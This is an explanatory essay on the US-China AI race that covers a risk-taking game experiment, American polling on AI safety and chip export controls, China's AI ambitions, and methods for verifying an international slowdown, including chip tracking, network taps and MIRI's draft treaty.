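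The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For a race of nine rounds, the rules give these expected earnings:

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | One Unsafe round against a rival who is always Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 |

At the two higher levels of risk, a pair does much better if both players stay safe. But one Unsafe round is enough to beat a careful rival, and it carries only a 10% chance of a setback even when the maximum risk is 90%. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' terms, this race is extremely decisive, because being half a step ahead wins the whole prize. Players often chose Unsafe at every level of risk, which is unsurprising given these incentives.

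Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and that a person's general taste for risk would predict their choices. Neither prediction held. They then looked for other patterns and found that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if the rival had just done so. For a player who had chosen Safe in the previous round and was level with the rival, the estimate corresponds to a rise in the chance of choosing Unsafe from, say, 50% to about 65%.

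The evidence is weaker for the result in the paper's title, that falling behind leads to unsafe choices. When both players had just chosen Safe, each additional step a player was ahead lowered their chance of choosing Unsafe, for example from 50% to 43%. That estimate is only just statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant when the analysis leaves out each player's first choice. After a player's own Unsafe move, the estimates instead suggest that players who are further ahead take slightly more risks.

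Supporters and critics of chip controls would both like to know whether holding a rival back makes it take more risks. This experiment can't show this, because players start level and can fall behind only by choosing Unsafe less often than their rival, so the player who is behind has always been the more careful one so far. A better test would randomly assign one player a handicap like the one an export control imposes, and compare that player's choices with those of players without a handicap.

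A setback in this game also hurts only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone. The players could not talk to each other or make agreements. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest adding monitoring, commitments, liability and a coordinated slowdown to later versions.

Older experiments on cooperation give some idea of what to expect. David Sally (1995) reviewed several decades of prisoner's dilemmas and similar games and found that letting people talk raised cooperation by around 40 percentage points, even though nothing bound them to keep their word. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg (2012) had groups of students pledge and then contribute money to prevent a simulated climate catastrophe. Groups nearly always raised enough when they knew the exact amount needed, but cooperation collapsed when they knew only a range, because each member could hope that a smaller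 total would do.

AI looks more like the case in which the students knew only a range, because nobody knows how capable a system must be before it becomes dangerous. Governments could treat AI as a trust dilemma if they agreed on where the danger begins. If they don't agree, each may keep going a little further, as the students did. Agreed tests for dangerous capabilities could therefore help an agreement hold, even if the tests made no model safer.

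How volunteers behave when playing for small sums is weak evidence of what Xi or Trump would do. The volunteers have no advisers, voters or armed forces, and their rivalry ends with the experiment. But an experiment can show that the rules of a race lead ordinary people to take risks even when they have no quarrel with each other. If so, replacing hostile leaders with friendly ones would not be enough to end a race whose rewards stayed the same.

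### What Americans want

Opinion polls measure whether voters would support a leader who raced or one who slowed down. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a survey of 3,488 adults from 22 to 28 June. Asked how important it was for the United States to lead the world in developing AI, 43% said extremely or very important, 34% said somewhat and 22% said not too or not at all. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say extremely or very important (54% against 34%), and people over 65 were more than twice as likely to say so as people under 30. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* sounds more hawkish, but Pew could also have reported a majority (77%) by including those who answered "somewhat important".

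More Americans want the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control than competing with China. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, 2026) reports that about eight in ten people surveyed in September 2026 said human control should be a government priority. Slightly fewer than half said the same of competing with China, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), which also reports that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) describes a March poll that put the two aims in the same order, although a coalition of artists' groups that wants limits on AI paid for it.

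Rating two aims separately is easy, since a person can call both important. When pollsters make people choose, the results depend on the words:

- A majority preferred stricter rules for AI even if the United States might lose its lead, in an April survey described in Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026).
- Americans were split over whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind, in a Politico poll that Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, reported in September. In the same poll, 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity.
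- Most wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), which appeared the same month.

"Stricter rules" probably sounds better than "slowing down", which may explain the gap between the April and September results. Change Research and Politico also offered choices that assume China would not slow down. More people might support a joint slowdown than a unilateral one, because neither country would have to fall behind. The answers are therefore weak evidence of what people think about mutual restraint.

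The most detailed poll on chip controls comes from an organisation that wants a total ban on sales to China. American Compass (2026) commissioned a YouGov survey of 1,000 people, matched to American registered voters, from 1 to 5 May. The questionnaire first stated that the United States was far ahead in AI chips and presented one argument for selling them and one for prohibiting sales. It then offered a middle option of selling chips a year or two behind the best. In the end, 58% chose to prohibit all sales, 33% to sell only the less advanced chips and 9% to sell the most advanced. Half of Democrats and two-thirds of Republicans wanted the complete ban.

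The wording may have increased support for the ban a little, because the argument for prohibition included the claim that China would never let an American company control its market anyway, and no rebuttal followed. But only 9% supported unrestricted sales, so different wording would probably not have produced a majority for them.

American Compass asked supporters of the ban to pick the best argument for it, and more chose the danger of AI in the hands of an authoritarian government (44%) than the need for the biggest possible lead (17%). In the summary, 54% of all respondents called winning the race important, but the detailed results add up to 50% (32% "very" and 18% "somewhat"). Another 25% answered that AI is not a race because everyone benefits from technological progress.

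Most Americans also did not think that denying China chips ruled out better relations. Before the May summit, 66% wanted Trump to seek a deal to increase economic cooperation, and 12% wanted him to take a hard line. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Say US Tariffs on China Have Been Bad for Both Nations* also finds that Republicans and Democrats agree on both technology restrictions and a trade deal. Only 34% favoured broad cuts in trade with China, down from 57% in 2021.

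American leaders have not followed these opinions closely. Washington was licensing H200 sales when most people in the YouGov survey wanted none, and Trump resists a slowdown while most adults think AI is moving too fast. Polls are more useful for judging what the public would tolerate from a president than for predicting policy. An American president who signed a joint slowdown would not obviously lose public support.

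### Asking people in China

It is much harder to learn what Chinese citizens think about a race. Foreign organisations must use licensed local firms to run surveys in China, and officials must approve questionnaires on social questions. Most international polls that include China therefore ask about AI in general. Stanford's AI Index reported in 2025 that 83% of Chinese respondents and 39% of American ones expected AI products to do more good than harm. However, Chinese online panels overrepresent educated city dwellers, and people who like AI products may have no opinion on whether China should beat the United States.

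People may also hide what they think. Political scientists check for this with a list experiment. One group sees three harmless statements, and another sees the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "I support the government". Everyone reports only how many statements they agree with, so no one is asked directly about the sensitive one. If the averages are 1.5 and 2.1, about 60% of people agree with the sensitive statement. In a 2024 study by Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick, more than 90% of Chinese respondents expressed support for the Communist Party when asked directly, but the estimate from the list experiment was between 50% and 70%.

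Asking people directly whether China should slow its AI development would have the same problem if they thought they knew the official answer. The Chinese public also has no vote on the matter. Researchers therefore judge whether China is racing mainly from official plans, company statements and spending.

### Is China racing for superintelligence?

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, disputed the usual American view, arguing that there was little evidence that China was racing to build superintelligence. Whether he is right depends partly on what the race is for. Beijing's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI shows that it is competing, but a country can try to lead in factory robots, medical software and exports without trying to build a system that outperforms people at everything.

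Official plans mostly fit that description. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading body, that China's AI should be strongly oriented towards applications. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set targets for adoption, including that AI agents and smart devices should reach more than 70% of their potential market by 2027. Chan told a committee of the US House of Representatives in April 2026 that Chinese developers focused on efficient models and on AI in the physical world, and that China was aggressively pursuing self-sufficiency in chips.

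At least some important people in Chinese AI are now very likely aiming at superintelligence. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's goal was AGI. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that AGI was only a starting point and that the final aim was artificial superintelligence. Alibaba was then spending 380 billion yuan over three years on cloud computing and AI. Wu did have customers and shareholders to impress, and American executives make similar statements for similar reasons.

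China's spending on computing is harder to interpret. The industry ministry's target for 2030 and DeepSeek's planned data centre would be useful in a race for superintelligence, but also for serving a billion people who use AI at work. China's largest sites are tiny compared with the largest American ones, which could mean that Beijing is not trying to race or that it cannot get enough chips to do so. Chan attributes the focus on efficiency to limited compute, limited capital and the government's priorities. If that is right, American controls explain some of China's apparent restraint, which might not last if the shortage ended.

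The evidence for a race is strongest in chips, where the government says it wants to replace foreign suppliers because it could lose them. For superintelligence, the public record shows ambitious companies and a government that mostly talks about applications. A secret state programme would look much the same from outside in its early stages, so the record can't rule one out.

### Can talk of a race start one?

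In 2018 Ó hÉigeartaigh and Stephen Cave warned that describing AI as a race could do harm even if nobody was racing. American politicians say that China is racing, so they support faster development and tighter chip controls. Chinese officials take both as evidence that the United States wants to dominate AI, and fund a faster effort of their own. American politicians can then cite that effort as proof that China is racing.

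According to the Cairo Review, American race rhetoric began with a concern in 2021 and 2022 that anyone might misuse advanced AI. The concern then narrowed to China, as an authoritarian state that might reach AGI first and gain "unspecified advantages". American policy came to combine support for companies pursuing AGI with efforts to slow China down. If this history is right, race talk and chip controls developed together, and it will be very hard to separate their effects on Beijing.

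In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario by the AI Futures Project, American decision-makers feel they must keep building more capable AI or lose catastrophically to China. The story ends in either a slowdown or a race that goes badly. *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, criticises the scenario as speculative science fiction. The scenario warns against racing, but readers who remember only the threatening rival could take it as a reason to hurry. However they read it, it can't be evidence about China's plans.

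NIPP (2026), a paper from the National Institute for Public Policy in Virginia, argues that the United States and China compete over technology because they want different kinds of world order and AI gives them power to shape it, not because of the words they use. On this view, Beijing would behave the same even if Washington stopped using the word "race". China's chip fund and its 2017 plan support this, since both came before most American talk of a race to AGI.

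Both accounts could be partly true, because political rivalry may explain why the countries compete, while race talk may influence what they compete for. The best evidence that talk matters comes from the United States, where Trump cites China as his reason for not slowing down. Similar evidence from China would be the government adopting superintelligence as a goal after hearing Americans describe it as one. So far the Chinese government has kept using its own terms, even after the September summit.

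Mistaken beliefs make this kind of spiral easier to start. In Pew Research Center's June survey, 36% of Americans thought China was more advanced in AI and 12% thought the United States was, although measurements of both models and compute put the United States ahead. John F. Kennedy campaigned to a similarly mistaken public in 1960, when he warned of a missile gap that did not exist. A politician today could win votes by promising to catch up with China in AI, even though the United States is ahead.

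Advice meant to manage the rivalry may also intensify it. CNAS (2026), a report by the Center for a New American Security, recommends that the United States keep its technology from helping Chinese AI and open diplomatic channels with China on AGI. It also proposes a scenario exercise on when and how the United States might intervene against a Chinese AGI project. The exercise could teach American officials how dangerous intervention would be, but Chinese officials can also read the recommendation and may see the exercise as a rehearsal.

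## Could an agreement be checked?

If the United States and China agreed to slow AI development, a government that could not tell whether its rival was complying would have a reason to break the limit first. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that good checks can make possible a deal that neither side would otherwise risk.

The checks do not have to be perfect. In Gan's main example, a 32% chance of catching a secret project in time was enough to make cheating unprofitable at the start of a pause. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, break the task down into four questions:

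- Did the owner of a data centre really do what it declared?
- Did the declared work comply with the rules?
- Did known data centres do anything else?
- Are there any hidden data centres?

A government that wants to cheat will do so in whatever way inspectors are least able to detect. Even perfect monitoring of known data centres does little good if the government has hidden another one in a warehouse.

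### Counting the chips

Inspectors could check an agreement by tracking AI chips, starting at the factory. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes a system that registers each new chip when it is made and follows it through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre. Because so few companies make the chips and their memory, inspectors would need access to only a few sites. If tracking failed, governments could halt production. Counting the chips would reveal how much compute each company owns, which is much less sensitive than its models or methods.

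Chips that companies have already sold are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's estimate that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which researchers could trace 15.7 million to an owner. They expect that further work could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Knowing who owns the chips also doesn't reveal where they are. Epoch AI searched for large data centres, but not small ones, and located only 15% of the total.

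A chip can help show where it is by signing replies to nearby servers, since the time each reply takes to arrive limits how far away the chip can be. But anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could make it appear to be somewhere else.

### Looking from outside

Governments can already use satellites to look for large data centres without needing permission. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, and its cooling equipment looks out of place on a building of that size. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit into a 12-metre container. The evidence for a detection limit of 10 megawatts comes from a single study, in which a program recognised every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, but owners can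 conceal large ones, and Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

Electricity records can narrow the search if the power company cooperates, because AI data centres use a lot of power day and night. But so do paper mills, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines. Neither satellite images nor electricity records show what the chips are computing.

### How much could a hidden project do?

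The danger of missing some chips depends on the limit an agreement sets. Limits on training usually cap the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Koopmanschap and Barten compare several proposals. One would ban training above 10²⁴ operations, and two would ban it only above 10²⁷, a thousand times higher.

Suppose the world's AI chips are equivalent to 20 million H100s, roughly the stock at the end of 2025, and 1% of them go uncounted. An H100 can perform 990 trillion operations a second at its peak, and training might use 40% of that. The hidden chips could then perform

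200,000 × 990 × 10¹² × 0.4 ≈ 7.9 × 10¹⁹ operations a second.

| Hidden chips | Share of the stock | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 29 days | 80 years |
| 10,000 | 0.05% | 3 days | 8 years |
| 200,000 | 1% | 3.5 hours | 5 months |
| 660,000 | 3.3% | 1 hour | 6 weeks |

The last row uses Epoch AI's middle estimate of how much compute smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's range is 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents.

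A site too small for satellites to recognise would need more than eight years to reach the higher limit, but could pass the lower one in days. The lower limit is safer if dangerous systems turn out to need little compute, but far harder to enforce. The table assumes that hidden chips work together efficiently, which is difficult if they are scattered over many buildings. But Nvidia's production in 2026 exceeds the total stock in this example, so 1% of the world's chips is now at least twice as many as in the example.

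### Inspectors inside the data centre

An inspector in a data centre can count the machines and check that nobody has added or removed any. She can also confirm that a machine is switched off, which is the simplest claim to verify. If the machine is on, she cannot tell by looking whether it is training a banned model or answering customers' questions. Reading the code and data would show which, but it could also expose the model's weights, users' messages and perhaps military secrets. Harack and colleagues call this conflict between transparency and security the central political challenge for some agreements.

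Inspectors and cameras are ready to use, as nuclear inspections have shown, but a government has to let them in. To cover hidden sites, an agreement would need to allow challenge inspections, in which one country demands access to a place the other has not declared.

### Records of what the chips did

Billing records are the easiest place to start. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud companies report each customer's compute to BIS or accredited auditors twice a year, calculated by multiplying peak speed, utilisation, time and number of chips. Customers could split their work among several companies, so the companies would have to share information.

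Power meters could provide a rough check on these figures. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* sets a target of 10% error or less for estimating an H100's compute from its power use. But 100,000 H100s running at 40% of their peak for 30 days perform about 10²⁶ operations, so a 10% error would be about 10²⁵. A forbidden training run ten times the lower limit could therefore fit within the margin of error at a single large site.

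Devices that record the data passing between machines could be more precise. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes a system that two hostile governments could use without trusting any chip in common:

1. Network taps copy the data and compute a short fingerprint of it, which would change if anyone altered the data.
2. The inspectors receive only the fingerprints, and the owner keeps the data.
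3. Later, the inspectors choose some of the records at random.
4. The owner puts those records into a sealed computer room, where machines check the fingerprints and repeat the work.
5. Only an agreed result, such as "matches" or "does not match", leaves the room.

Random samples can be small if cheating involves many separate pieces of work. If inspectors check one record in 10,000 and a secret project produces 50,000 suspicious ones, the chance of missing them all is 0.9999^50,000, or about 0.7%. A mismatch might also come from a software error or a faulty chip. If inspectors treated every mismatch as cheating, false alarms would soon wreck the agreement, but if they excused too many, a cheater could pass off violations as technical faults. Cankaya wants the system to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

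A simpler device limits how fast machines can exchange data. In training, copies of a model must keep sharing corrections to their numbers, but copies that answer users can work separately. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, tested this idea on two machines with two Nvidia A100 chips each. Training sent 2 to 3 gigabytes a second between the machines, while answering questions and generating images or video sent less than 1 megabyte a second. At 1 megabyte a second, one exchange of corrections for a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 would take about 15 days.

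The test also included a training method that exchanges corrections only once every 500 steps. This cut the traffic about a hundredfold, but Sarbakysh and Moskvin concluded that the limit withstood this basic attempt at evasion. Better methods could weaken it. Loading a model onto the machines also briefly exceeds the limit, so inspectors would have to allow exceptions. The limit would reveal almost nothing about a company's secrets, but the test used only four chips, too few to show that it would work in a large data centre.

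Security features built into AI chips could give the clearest view of what the chips are doing. Nvidia and Huawei have both built or announced chips with some of these features, but Baker and colleagues expect attackers to be able to defeat current versions. Each government would also have to trust that the other country's chip makers had not built in backdoors.

### People who know

A secret project needs staff, and any of them might report it. Suppose each person has a 1 in 500 chance of doing so in a given year. With 1,000 people, the chance of at least one report that year is about 86%, but with 50 it is only about 10%. Those figures assume that people decide independently, which is unlikely if a security service chooses them for their loyalty. A promise to protect whistleblowers means little if the government making it is the one cheating, so they might need a way to leave the country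 with their families.

Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes, interviews and spying the most readily available methods, though nobody knows how well they would work. A confidential channel can let whistleblowers report a violation without revealing other secrets. But if AI agents take over more of the research, a secret project will need fewer people, so this check will become weaker.

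### How ready is the technology?

In 2025, Harack and colleagues judged that nobody could yet verify compliance with rules on what data centres compute, but that five years of serious work could make it possible. Even then, checks on AI-enabled weapons would remain limited, so the Shenzhen promise on military AI is one of the hardest to verify.

Verification tests in 2026 are still small. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the engineering firm Amodo, describes a pilot of network taps and repeated computation on one rack of H200s. It also reports that leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government on 28 July to support tools for pacing AI development.

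Lucid Computing is fitting devices to two servers with eight H100s each at a government-funded research institute. The institute will try to defeat the devices without showing Lucid its plan in advance, and the results will be public even if the devices fail. Lucid admits that its system is "not a treaty-grade verification stack" and that nobody has worked out how to scale from two servers to 100,000 chips. Cankaya's design depends on repeating computations to check them, but a review by Amodo, which Lucid cites, found no work yet on testing this step against deliberate attempts to defeat it. Counting chips and watching large sites could therefore begin soon, but reliable checks on how the chips are used probably could not.

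### One complete treaty

The treaty drafted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) shows what an agreement would need if its aim were to prevent superintelligence. The United States and China would lead a coalition and run its executive council. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* sets these limits:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
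| Training up to 10²² operations | Free |
| Training from 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Training above 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Groups of chips more powerful than 16 H100s | Allowed only in monitored facilities |

These limits are strict enough to stop anyone from training another model the size of DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, although people could keep using existing models. MIRI sets the limits low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system.

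A cluster of 16 H100s running at 40% of its peak speed would need five years to perform 10²⁴ operations. But each year, better methods have cut the compute needed for a given level of capability to about a third. After three more years of this progress, the same 16 chips could match a model trained at today's limit in about ten weeks. The treaty therefore bans research that would bring superintelligence closer or make violations harder to detect. Inspectors would interview researchers. MIRI thinks only thousands or tens of thousands of them have the skills to do such research.

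This ban would be much harder to enforce than a limit on chips, because a researcher can work out an idea on paper. Lists of people to watch could also help an authoritarian government control its scientists. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that governments might misuse such checks and that cheats could learn from research on the checks. MIRI accepts some risk of authoritarian abuse but thinks an unrestricted race would concentrate power more.

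MIRI has already had to fix one gap in its chip limit. An evader could train a model on thousands of small clusters linked over the internet, each below the limit of 16 H100 chips or their equivalent. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) simulates such networks and proposes also limiting each cluster's memory to 1,280 gigabytes. An older A100 can have as much memory as an H100 but only about a third of its speed, so the original rule allowed about 50 A100s per cluster and the new one allows 16. The change nearly doubles the cost of evasion and requires five times as many sites. The post argues that technicians would have to visit tens of thousands of sites, and that some technicians would probably reveal the operation.

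Other critics question whether the treaty is the right answer. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) examines *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book that inspired the treaty. The book argues at length that superintelligence would be catastrophic, but it argues less fully that a treaty is the best way to prevent a catastrophe or that governments must adopt one now.

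Detection would not stop a government that left the treaty openly. Its data centres would still exist, and it could start training within days. MIRI considered having the chips destroyed, which might delay such a country by a decade or more, but its proposal would keep them so that people could continue to use safe AI. The proposal relies on diplomacy, sanctions and, if necessary, action to disrupt violators' projects.

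The biggest problem may be timing, because limits on training may no longer be enough by the time both governments are willing to accept them. MIRI wrote that governments would need more intrusive controls once AI could do much of the work of AI development, because running existing models could then produce better ones. Amodei says AI already does a growing share of that work.

### What chip controls do to later checks

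Export controls can make an agreement easier to check by keeping chip production in a few countries. MIRI's treaty would use them against countries that refuse to join, and Baker and colleagues suggest using them to keep AI hardware in cooperative states. The controls could also give the United States something to offer in negotiations. Baker and colleagues argue that if American officials could verify how exported chips were used, they could relax bans on exports to whole countries. A Chinese company might then get H200s with monitoring devices attached in exchange for proof that it was not training a forbidden model.

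Some people think the United States could keep its AI lead without an agreement. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) raises the possibility that strong chip controls and very good protection of model weights could be enough. Even then, Chinese officials would have no way to check how American developers used that lead.

If the controls push China to build its own chip industry, inspectors will later have less information about how many chips it has. TSMC knows how many chips it has made for Nvidia, but outsiders have to estimate Huawei's output from its memory supply. If their estimate for 2026 were 10% too low, China would have 88,000 more H100-equivalents than they thought. Those chips could exceed MIRI's limit in eight hours and the higher limit in about 11 months. Inspectors could count new chips at Chinese factories once Beijing let them in, but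 they would still have to reconstruct several years of earlier production.

Diversion causes a similar problem, because smugglers hide the records that inspectors would need. A company could not register illegally bought chips without admitting how it got them, so it might keep them secret even if its government wanted to comply. An agreement could offer an amnesty for chips that owners declare by a certain date. Owners might then declare many of them, but Washington would be forgiving the people it is now prosecuting.

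A count inside China's borders would also miss chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips through a Japanese cloud company. The remote access rule of November 2026 could help, since operators that have to find out which customers need a licence will keep better records. But if the rule drives Chinese companies to domestic data centres, foreign inspectors will see less of what they do.

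The controls also affect whether China would trust the monitoring devices. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in its H20 chip, and the company denied there were any. A feature that reports a chip's location could support a treaty, but it could also help Washington enforce its own export ban. Chinese officials would have good reason to reject it unless their engineers had helped design it.

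Some Chinese and Western researchers are trying to prepare for that. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published five days after the Shenzhen summit, calls for research on methods that both countries could trust. Export controls may hinder even this work, since American engineers could need a licence to share details of advanced chips with Chinese colleagues helping to test the monitors.
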